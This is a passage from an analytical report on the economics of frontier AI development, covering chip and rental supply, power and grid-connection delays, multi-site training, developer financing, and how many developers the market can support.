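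Companies can use custom chips instead of Nvidia's, but they still depend on the same suppliers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 use the same TSMC process as Nvidia's Rubin and compete with it for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). While TSMC capacity and HBM are scarce, another custom design mostly changes who gets the chips. It increases the total supply only if it uses wafers and memory more efficiently.

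Designing a chip is also slow for a newcomer. OpenAI announced its agreement with Broadcom in 2025, and Broadcom has only recently begun shipping the first chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Renting TPUs from Google is easier, but a small developer still competes with very large customers. Anthropic has arranged for several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

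### How suppliers allocate scarce chips

Large buyers have an advantage at every stage of production. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" because it decides which customers get its 3-nanometre wafers. TSMC favours AI companies over phone makers because AI chips sell for more and provide most of its growth. Samsung has long-term agreements with ten large customers, and such contracts cover 60–70% of its capacity. Nvidia can offer to pay suppliers upfront for new production lines, which a small chip designer could not afford.

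Hyperscalers accounted for just over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, or $60 billion of $108 billion. Sales to everyone else, including neoclouds, almost tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew 71%. More companies are buying AI chips, then, but small developers still can't rent them easily.

Rental terms have become much stricter. In late 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that cloud providers now often want as much as 30% upfront, and that some require a guarantor.

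The same article cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for a 60% rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts over the year to October 2026. That would bring the price from $1.70 an hour to about $2.70, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. Rents for newer chips rose faster. Between January and October, they went up 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, compared with 35% for the H100, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

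Contract length matters more than the hourly price. At $2.70 an hour, the 90-day run on 100,000 H100s costs about $580 million. If the provider requires a three-year contract, the developer must commit to $7.1 billion, and a 30% deposit would be $2.1 billion. A start-up without many customers may have no use for the chips once the run ends.

Small developers describe supply as unreliable as well as expensive. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the newspaper that many announced data centres had been cancelled or had turned out much smaller than planned. Arcee, which develops open-weight models, had secured money and computing capacity from an infrastructure company, but the deal collapsed when that company's data centre was delayed. Another start-up, backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, could not find a suitable two-month contract for just 120 chips. These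 are individual accounts, but SemiAnalysis had the same experience in early 2026, when it asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster and found that all of them had already committed their chips.

### Can anyone with money buy a frontier cluster?

Some rich buyers can get chips, but offering a higher price does not reliably secure them. In September 2026, a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month for each eight-chip H100 server on a three-month rental, 15% above the highest listed rent in the Yangtze River Delta, and found none. A supplier in that region was offering a few servers for 87,000 yuan a month on a one-year rental, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. Export controls make the Chinese market unusual, but the American contracts also show that owners prefer a long commitment to a high price for a few months.

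New chips also take a long time to arrive, even for the largest buyers. In April 2026, Meta announced a partnership with Broadcom for custom chips, and deliveries of its initial one-gigawatt order will begin in the second half of 2027.

A buyer that needs computing power quickly therefore has to find an existing cluster. In late March 2026, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk at xAI to negotiate for computing power, and by May Anthropic had agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of capacity from Musk's SpaceX. The deal may be worth up to $45 billion. Anthropic also approached Meta, which decided to keep its chips for now. A developer can thus lease a frontier-sized cluster within about two months if a company that owns one is willing.

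The chips must also be in a single cluster, or pretraining slows down. Until June 2025, the largest site tracked by Epoch AI had a capacity of about 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than the roughly 250,000 that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so more sites should now be large enough. But their owners built most of them for themselves or for a particular customer.

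Brokers can find smaller lots of chips. San Francisco Compute, which rents out other companies' chips, found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop in rural America. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 43,000 H100s, and a developer renting them in lots of 120 would have to sign about 360 leases.

Scattered chips are more useful for research. A test with 1% of that run's compute needs only about 430 H100s for three months, so a newcomer could do a good deal of its research on small clusters while waiting for a large one.

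Waiting for chips makes catching up more expensive. Suppose a developer orders a cluster today and receives it in eighteen months. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the cluster would have to be about eleven times as powerful as today's largest to match the largest runs by then. If they grow only as fast as chip sales, it would still have to be four times as powerful.

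## How much electricity training needs, and how hard it is to get

Frontier developers can easily afford the electricity to run their chips, but a new site may wait years for a grid connection, longer than the data centre takes to build.

### Electricity is a small part of the cost

A site that draws one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, all year round uses

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million megawatt-hours

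At $60 per megawatt-hour, using one gigawatt continuously for a year costs $526 million. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (Investing.com, 2025) reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates the cost of building a one-gigawatt data center at about $35 billion, while Nvidia estimates $50–60 billion. On Bernstein's figures, computing hardware accounts for about $20 billion. If the hardware loses 28% of its value in the first year, as in the example of the 100,000 H100s, depreciation that year is $5.6 billion, more than ten times the electricity bill.

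Epoch AI estimates that electricity makes up about 7% of the cost of owning and running a hyperscaler's one-gigawatt site, close to the 2–6% that the 2024 cost study found for model development. Spread over the life of its equipment, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including about $590 million for electricity. Epoch assumes that electricity costs $83.40 per megawatt-hour, that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. If the price of electricity doubled, the site's total cost would rise by only 7%.

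On the same figures, each month that a finished site waits for power costs its owner about $660 million, more than a year's electricity. Developers therefore care far more about how soon a site gets its electricity, or "speed-to-power", than about the price of that electricity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented gas generators that trucks could bring to the site.

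### How much power a run needs

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of the servers, network, cooling and power distribution. The example run on 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 170 megawatts at peak. It would draw less on average, about 130 megawatts under the assumptions used to calculate its electricity bill, but the site must be able to supply the peak.

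By the same measure, the 43,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in three months need 73 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 10 GW could power about 3.7 million Grace Blackwell chips, or 2,700 watts per chip. At that rate, OpenAI's 100,000-chip cluster for GPT-6 Astra would need about 270 megawatts.

Many sites are now large enough for such runs. In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. That is an average of 159 megawatts each. These were the five largest:

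| Site | Users | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These figures are for IT power, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50%. Epoch estimates IT power from the number of chips when it knows that number, and otherwise from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the sites in the table is uncertain.

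More power does not always mean more computing. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips, needs about 1,270 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while Abilene needs about 810. A developer with a fixed supply of power could get over 50% more computing from Abilene's chips than from New Carlisle's.

The largest sites are growing quickly, but not as quickly as Epoch expected. Epoch forecast that five sites would reach a gigawatt in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). By late November, two had reached a gigawatt of IT power alone, and Abilene had probably passed a gigawatt if cooling is included.

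### Power for the runs of 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that single sites of 1 to 5 GW would be possible by 2030, and that they would allow training runs of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP. It started from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s in 72 days, using 27 megawatts for about 4×10^25 FLOP. Epoch expected the chips of 2030 to do four times as much computing per unit of energy, and expected a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that again. A one-gigawatt site has 37 times as much power as Meta used, so in 72 days it could perform

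4×10^25 × 37 × 4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10^28 FLOP.

A 5 GW site could do five times as much. If it also ran for 300 days instead of 72, the total would be about 2.5×10^29, near the top of Epoch's range. The length of the run therefore contributes about as much to the width of the range as the size of the site.

Colossus 2 has almost reached the bottom of the range four years early. The whole site could perform 6.8×10^27 FLOP in 90 days using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, and it would pass 10^28 FLOP after about four and a half months. No developer is known to have used a whole site of this size for a single training run. Astra's cluster is only about a quarter of Abilene's present capacity, and the rest of such a site can serve users or run experiments.

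Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, made a newer forecast in 2025. Epoch AI describes how they calculated the growth in the power that the largest runs need:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

If compute grows 4.5 times a year, efficiency 1.4 times and run length 1.15 times, the power needed for a training run grows about 2.8 times a year. Researchers estimated a range of 2.2 to 2.9 times, and the lower figure matches past growth. They concluded that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They did not examine in detail whether anyone could supply that much, and doubted the upper end most.

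At the same growth rates, starting from Astra's 270 MW, the largest training runs would need 1.3 to 2.3 GW in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch tracks for that year, should have about 2.3 GW of IT power, so a single site could still power such a run. By 2030 the largest runs would probably need either a much bigger site or several sites working together.

### Why a connection takes so long

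The world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, while the United States alone has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the constraint is connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid, not a general shortage of energy. Before connecting either, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and whether the lines need upgrades. The median wait to connect a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, wait up to seven years for a connection, according to CSIS.

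Speculative requests make the queues longer. In October 2025, Oncor, a utility on the Texas grid operated by ERCOT, had about 186 GW of prospective data centres in its queue, according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sees AI Data Center Boom Hitting a Power Bottleneck*. That was nearly twelve times the IT power of all the sites Epoch was tracking a year later. Developers will never build most of these projects, but utilities still have to work out which ones are real.

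PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., has a similar problem. It expects peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. PJM (2026) announced in July that its auction for 2028/29 had fallen 6,831 MW short of what it needed for reliability, even at the maximum price. PJM can still operate with this shortfall, but with smaller reserves and a higher risk of blackouts.

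Capacity prices also matter little to data centres. The price in PJM's capacity auction rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*. For a one-gigawatt site, $325 per megawatt per day comes to $119 million a year, or 1.4% of the site's yearly cost in Epoch's model. The increase affects households more. New Jersey's utility board blamed PJM's capacity prices for most of a $23 to $28 increase in monthly bills in 2025.

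PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 megawatts from new power plants and other sources. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). By November the purchase had shrunk, possibly to as little as 630 megawatts, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from data centres and other large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

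A shorter queue would help newcomers, but not soon. On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve a process that would study new data centres and new power plants together in 12 months. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM would start taking applications in late November 2027, so a developer that applied then would get its results around the end of 2028. It might still have to wait for new lines or substations.

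Equipment is another source of delay. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a site, took 24 to 30 months to arrive before the AI boom and now take four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI. The paper also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and that the utility AEP Ohio had paused all new data-centre connections. Developers that want to generate their own power also face a wait for gas turbines, for which Latitude Media reported a backlog of orders in 2025.

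Political opposition is growing too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists it, along with grid capacity and permits, among the tightening constraints in the United States, although American projects still move faster than those in most other countries. Some authorities have imposed moratoria on data centres, and opponents of the moratoria have challenged them in court as unconstitutional, according to a headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!. Much of the anger is about electricity bills. *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Ohio's consumer advocate and other watchdogs asked FERC to stop PJM from holding its December auction.

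PJM also plans less favourable terms for newcomers. In July its board announced a plan to apply special rules, from June 2027, to new large customers that do not bring enough of their own generating capacity, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). PJM would also keep a register of large customers whose power it could cut when supply is short.

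### Can developers get round the grid?

In December 2025, four researchers argued in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Because electricity is such a small part of the cost, a developer can pay far more than the normal price to get it sooner.

On-site gas is the most direct way to do this. If it doubled the one-gigawatt site's electricity bill, it would add about $590 million a year, which is less than the cost of leaving the site idle for a month. Epoch AI describes how xAI's first Memphis site started with on-site generation and later moved to the grid, using its own generators only when demand on the grid was high. Meta also used hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power to start one of its sites.

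Generating a whole gigawatt on site is harder and may require a new gas pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch knew of no planned AI data centre with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power. By mid-2026, the research company Cleanview had counted at least 57 proposed or completed on-site gas projects totalling about 73 GW, according to Particle.news. That averages 1.3 GW per project, but the total includes proposals, which developers cannot all build quickly if turbines are scarce.

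Building a large power supply also costs much more than buying electricity. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, and to take three to five years to build. For the $20 billion of hardware in Bernstein's estimate, that would be about $8 billion, which a hyperscaler can afford but a start-up would struggle to pay.

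Another option is to use the grid when other customers don't need it. Operators build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so many power plants stand idle most of the time. One gas plant in Maryland generates only 2% of the electricity it could in a year. A 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, found that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres that agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year (0.25% of the time). A training run can easily slow down or pause for that long.

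PJM has proposed a service of this kind, but the grid still needs enough power for the rest of the year. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, a federal advisory board concluded that operators can move some inference to regions with more power but still need dependable supply. Batteries can cover short gaps and smooth the sudden swings in power that AI data centres cause, but they need a source of electricity to charge them.

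The largest sites are good evidence that well-funded developers can overcome these obstacles. Abilene grew from about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 to about a million in November 2026. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in early September 2025 and was the world's largest AI data centre 15 months later, according to Epoch AI's records. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

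But Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started and the project is likely to be finished, so its data cover few of the projects that never got a connection. The delays in the plans for 2026 suggest that there were many such projects. Both sides may be right if a few very rich developers can get power quickly while many other projects wait.

### Training across several sites

A company can also combine the power of several smaller sites. During pretraining, the chips process a large batch of text and work out how to correct the model's parameters before starting the next batch. In data parallelism, each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then combine their corrections and update every copy in the same way. They need to exchange data only once per batch, so the method works over long distances if the links are fast enough.

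Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW training run would need if a company placed data centres near 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. It assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, far larger than any whose size is public. The sites would take about 4.8 seconds to process each batch. The corrections they exchange would come to about 1.15 million gigabits when sent as 16-bit numbers. Epoch assumed dedicated fibre-optic links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, which would transfer the corrections in 0.19 seconds. The distance of 4,800 kilometres would add 0.02 seconds.

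Even if the chips sat idle while they waited, a 100-day run would take less than five days longer. In 100 days the sites could perform 5×10^28 FLOP. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the data centres' construction cost. The servers would cost about another $150 billion.

Nobody has built the network these calculations describe, so the practical evidence comes from smaller cases. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Reinforcement learning should be easier to split, because sites can generate attempts separately and exchange data less often.

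Splitting a run across sites also means that more links can fail, engineers have more to coordinate, and the company needs permits in several states. A new training method might require more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer a single site when one can supply enough power, and to use several for runs above 10 GW. Microsoft is already planning a network between its large AI data centres.

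This method helps a company with several large sites connected by its own fibre. It is much less useful to a small developer leasing scattered clusters. Training over the public internet is a different problem because the links are far slower.

### Does power limit the number of developers?

At the present scale, power alone does not restrict frontier training to a handful of developers. The sites Epoch tracks could together power dozens of training runs the size of Astra's at once if their owners used them for nothing else.

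A newcomer's difficulty is getting access to one of these sites. If it leases one, it depends on the owner, which may be a competitor. If it builds its own, it waits for a grid connection behind companies that applied years ago, and in PJM's area it may get a less dependable supply unless it brings its own generation. Epoch AI notes that utilities also hesitate to build expensive connections for young AI companies that might go bankrupt, which is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic relied on larger partners for their data centres.

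The difficulty of getting power therefore mainly favours companies that are already building. If a developer starts today and gets its grid connection at the end of 2028, its rivals' largest training runs may by then draw 1.3 to 2.3 GW. Existing developers without their own sites have so far found it easier to rent from companies that have them, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, than to wait for a grid connection.

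## How developers pay, and how many the market can support

OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Neither company earns enough from customers to pay for that growth, so both also rely on investors, lenders and suppliers. Google and Meta can instead use profits from their much older businesses.

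### Parent companies

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google expects capital expenditure of $195–205 billion in 2026 and Meta $135–145 billion. Amazon plans $220 billion and Microsoft $170 billion. Together the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Much of this money buys data centres that the companies rent out, including to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the totals are not AI development budgets. Still, OpenAI's entire computing budget for 2026 is about a quarter of Google's capital expenditure.

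Epoch AI projects that the hyperscalers will spend over $1 trillion in 2027. Bank of America estimates as much as $1.163 trillion, which would put their cash flow at about negative $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Even these companies now borrow. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital expenditure at Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. The rating agency Moody's still considers the balance sheets of the first four very strong, but Oracle's rating is close to junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026).

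Shareholders are more nervous than the rating agencies. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% after it announced a record quarterly profit, because it also raised its spending forecast by $15 billion. They fell more than 12% after its third-quarter results. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

### Revenue and investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to pay their bills. These were their finances in autumn 2026:

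| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Funds at the end of September | $132 billion | over $130 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion | about $750 billion by 2030 |
| Latest share sale | $81 billion (public listing) | $11 billion (first part of a private round) |

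The Anthropic figures come mainly from its stock exchange filings, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). OpenAI publishes no accounts, so most of its figures come from people who spoke to reporters. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the operating loss in the table, but Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts it at $13.5 billion. The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

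Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic revenue jumps to US$16.8 billion in quarter before IPO* (2026). It made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 only because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but that figure includes items related to bonds convertible into its shares.

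Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On 19 November it raised another $81.3 billion in the largest public offering ever. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, raised $86 billion in June, but that total includes extra shares bought by its underwriters. Anthropic's underwriters have a similar option, which would bring its offering to about $93.5 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

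OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. Its annualised revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and usage, was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently reduced the size of its funding round and the valuation it was seeking. The company has also put off a public listing until 2027. Investors nevertheless valued it at $1.25 trillion and are still funding it, even though its operating losses exceed its revenue.

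### Suppliers and lenders

Cloud and chip companies often invest in the developers that buy from them. In late 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia planned to invest more than $15 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic committed to spend tens of billions of dollars on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

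Critics call such deals circular, because the supplier's investment can return to it as sales. That can make demand for chips look stronger than it is. But $15 billion is less than 2% of Anthropic's spending commitments, so customers, other investors or lenders will have to provide almost all of the money.

Suppliers can also help by guaranteeing a developer's debts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, in which Anthropic leased more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for five years. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal. That company buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the chips can be leased to another user or sold, and Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, covers remaining losses on $30 billion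 of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. The largest part of the guaranteed debt, $24 billion, carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of the difference, because the lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last.

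Five other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres for Anthropic. They lease the buildings to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But The Information called capital, "not compute", the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These three companies borrow to buy chips that they rent out, and they have weaker credit than Google.

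I would not read Epoch's case as evidence about newcomers.

 

Anthropic was growing exceptionally fast, and two large suppliers stood to profit from its purchases. A start-up without such a backer would pay at least the higher interest rate, if anyone would lend to it. Even Anthropic warned in its filing that it could lose some of its contracted capacity if its partners couldn't get funding to buy chips.

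### How many developers can the market pay for?

A developer pays for research and training whether its model has a thousand customers or a billion, so this is a fixed cost. It has to cover that cost from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. If developers share the market equally, the number that can survive is at most

(industry revenue × gross margin) ÷ fixed R&D cost per firm

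To take an illustrative case, suppose that the industry earns $150 billion a year, keeps 50% after serving costs, and that each developer spends $15 billion on R&D:

$150 billion × 50% ÷ $15 billion = 5 developers

If the margin falls to 30%, only three developers can break even. Unequal market shares also reduce the number. At the original margin, each developer in this example needs a fifth of the market to cover its R&D. If one has half the market, another has 30% and three smaller firms split the rest, only the two largest break even.

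Real figures suggest that the market could support anywhere from two to almost six developers. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in about $108 billion a year in revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, or 66% after partner fees and marketing as well. If both companies kept 66%, they would have $71 billion a year for R&D. Anthropic's R&D computing cost at least $12 billion a year in the first half, and at $12 billion each, the market could support almost six developers. But if R&D still took two-thirds of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter, as it did in the first half, that cost had risen to about $26 billion a year, and the market could support only two or three.

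These estimates leave out researchers' pay and the revenue of every other developer, and OpenAI's margin is probably lower than Anthropic's. The largest uncertainty is the R&D budget, which developers choose.

### Why a larger market may not support more developers

The economist John Sutton studied industries of this kind in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. For a salt producer, technology largely determines the cost of building a plant, so a larger market has room for more producers. Soft-drink makers also compete through advertising, and each can spend more to take customers from the others. Sutton called these advertising costs endogenous because they result from competition between the firms. He later applied the theory to R&D.

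When costs are endogenous, budgets can grow along with the market and leave no room for more firms. Suppose that a newcomer could win a share *a* of the industry's gross profit, *G*, by spending *k* times the usual R&D budget, *F*. This is unprofitable only if

a × G ≤ k × F

The usual budget must therefore be at least a × G ÷ k. The number of firms can't exceed G ÷ F, so it can't exceed k ÷ a either, however large the market is.

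In the illustrative market, gross profit is $75 billion, enough to support five developers with the usual budget of $15 billion each. If a newcomer could win 60% of that profit by tripling the usual budget, it would spend $45 billion, earn $45 billion and break even. If the market doubled and budgets stayed at $15 billion, ten developers could survive, but the newcomer could spend the same $45 billion and earn $90 billion. Developers that want to keep their customers would have to spend more too, until the usual budget reached $30 billion and the market again supported five developers.

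Recent spending fits this theory only partly. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, while its computing for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. But Anthropic usually books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its budget may have lagged behind its revenue. Its purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later.

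The limit also depends on how many customers a developer can win by spending more. If a developer that tripled its budget won only 30% of the gross profit, ten developers could survive. As Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth showed, spending more doesn't guarantee a better model. A developer also gains less from extra spending when competitors can quickly copy its advances.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

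In 2023, the policy researcher Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can. Developing a frontier model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. The same model can also write code, translate and answer legal questions, which lets its developer spread the development cost over many markets. Vipra and Korinek expected much more competition among models behind the frontier.

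The same logic applies to the illustrative market, where five developers together spend $75 billion a year on R&D and a monopolist could spend $15 billion.

No monopoly has emerged so far. The Tech Portal reports that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, when Anthropic had overtaken it with 32% and Google had 20%. Customers still moved mostly among a few large developers.

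A shortage of chips helps to explain this. According to Anthropic's filing, customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, so the company could not have served the whole market even if every customer had preferred Claude. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of extra short-term capacity, at considerably higher prices than under its long-term contracts. While chips are scarce, serving more customers can raise a developer's average cost, which protects its rivals. That protection would weaken if chips became plentiful.

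Customers also have good reasons to use more than one supplier. A business that relies on a single model is vulnerable to outages and price rises, and a competitor may soon release a better model. This probably keeps a second and third developer in the market, but few customers need ten suppliers.

Price competition is harder to interpret. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and Anthropic reduced the cost of a task by about 40% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A secure monopolist would have had less reason to cut prices. But lower prices can also reduce margins, so that the market supports fewer developers. Anthropic reports that it preserved its margins, partly by making its models more efficient. A less efficient rival could not have preserved its margins at the same prices.

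Parent companies may keep more developers in the field than the formula allows. Meta can justify developing a model because it improves its advertising business, even if few people pay for the model itself. Investors can also support extra developers for a while, because they pay for expected profits. If they expect industry revenue to reach $600 billion, the illustrative formula allows 20 developers at today's budgets. If they expect a monopoly, they may even fund several developers, because each investor hopes to own the winner.

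Vipra and Korinek's argument therefore seems better at explaining why there would be few frontier developers than why there would be only one. Cheap capital has also delayed a test of the argument, because it lets developers whose sales don't cover their R&D stay in the market for now.

### What would happen if funding fell?

OpenAI would be in the most difficult position. With $130 billion, it could cover its operating loss of $10.9 billion a quarter for about three years if nothing changed. But it also has commitments of $750 billion by the end of the decade. Paid over four years, these would average over $180 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $50 billion. Without new money or much faster growth, OpenAI would have to renegotiate those contracts and cut its R&D.

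Anthropic could last longer. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, and about $448 billion by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Its cash and the proceeds of its listing would bring the total to roughly $500 billion, leaving about $13 billion a year for everything except computing. Partner fees and marketing alone now cost about that much, so Anthropic would still need to increase revenue or cut costs.

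Revenue might fall along with funding. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its commitments remain. Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest contracts unless the supplier breaks them. The main exception is its deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which either side can end with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

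Cancelling that deal would save Anthropic up to $37 billion a year, but the owner of a competing developer would lose the same amount. Oracle already has a weak credit rating, and OpenAI is one of its major customers, so it would be vulnerable if OpenAI could not pay. Trouble at one developer could therefore reduce the money available to others.

Google and Meta could continue if they could no longer borrow, because their operations still bring in roughly enough cash to cover their present capital expenditure. They would mainly have to stop increasing it. Microsoft and Amazon are in a similar position and could afford to develop frontier models themselves or buy a developer that had run out of money.

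A fall in funding would also make computing cheaper, because the chips would still exist and lenders would need new users for any that a failed developer left behind. If one-year H100 contracts returned to their October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, the 90-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $370 million instead of $580 million. Smaller developers that still had cash could then afford larger runs, even as some of the biggest spenders dropped out.

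## The companies with enough compute today

An organisation that can train frontier models today has to pass five tests:

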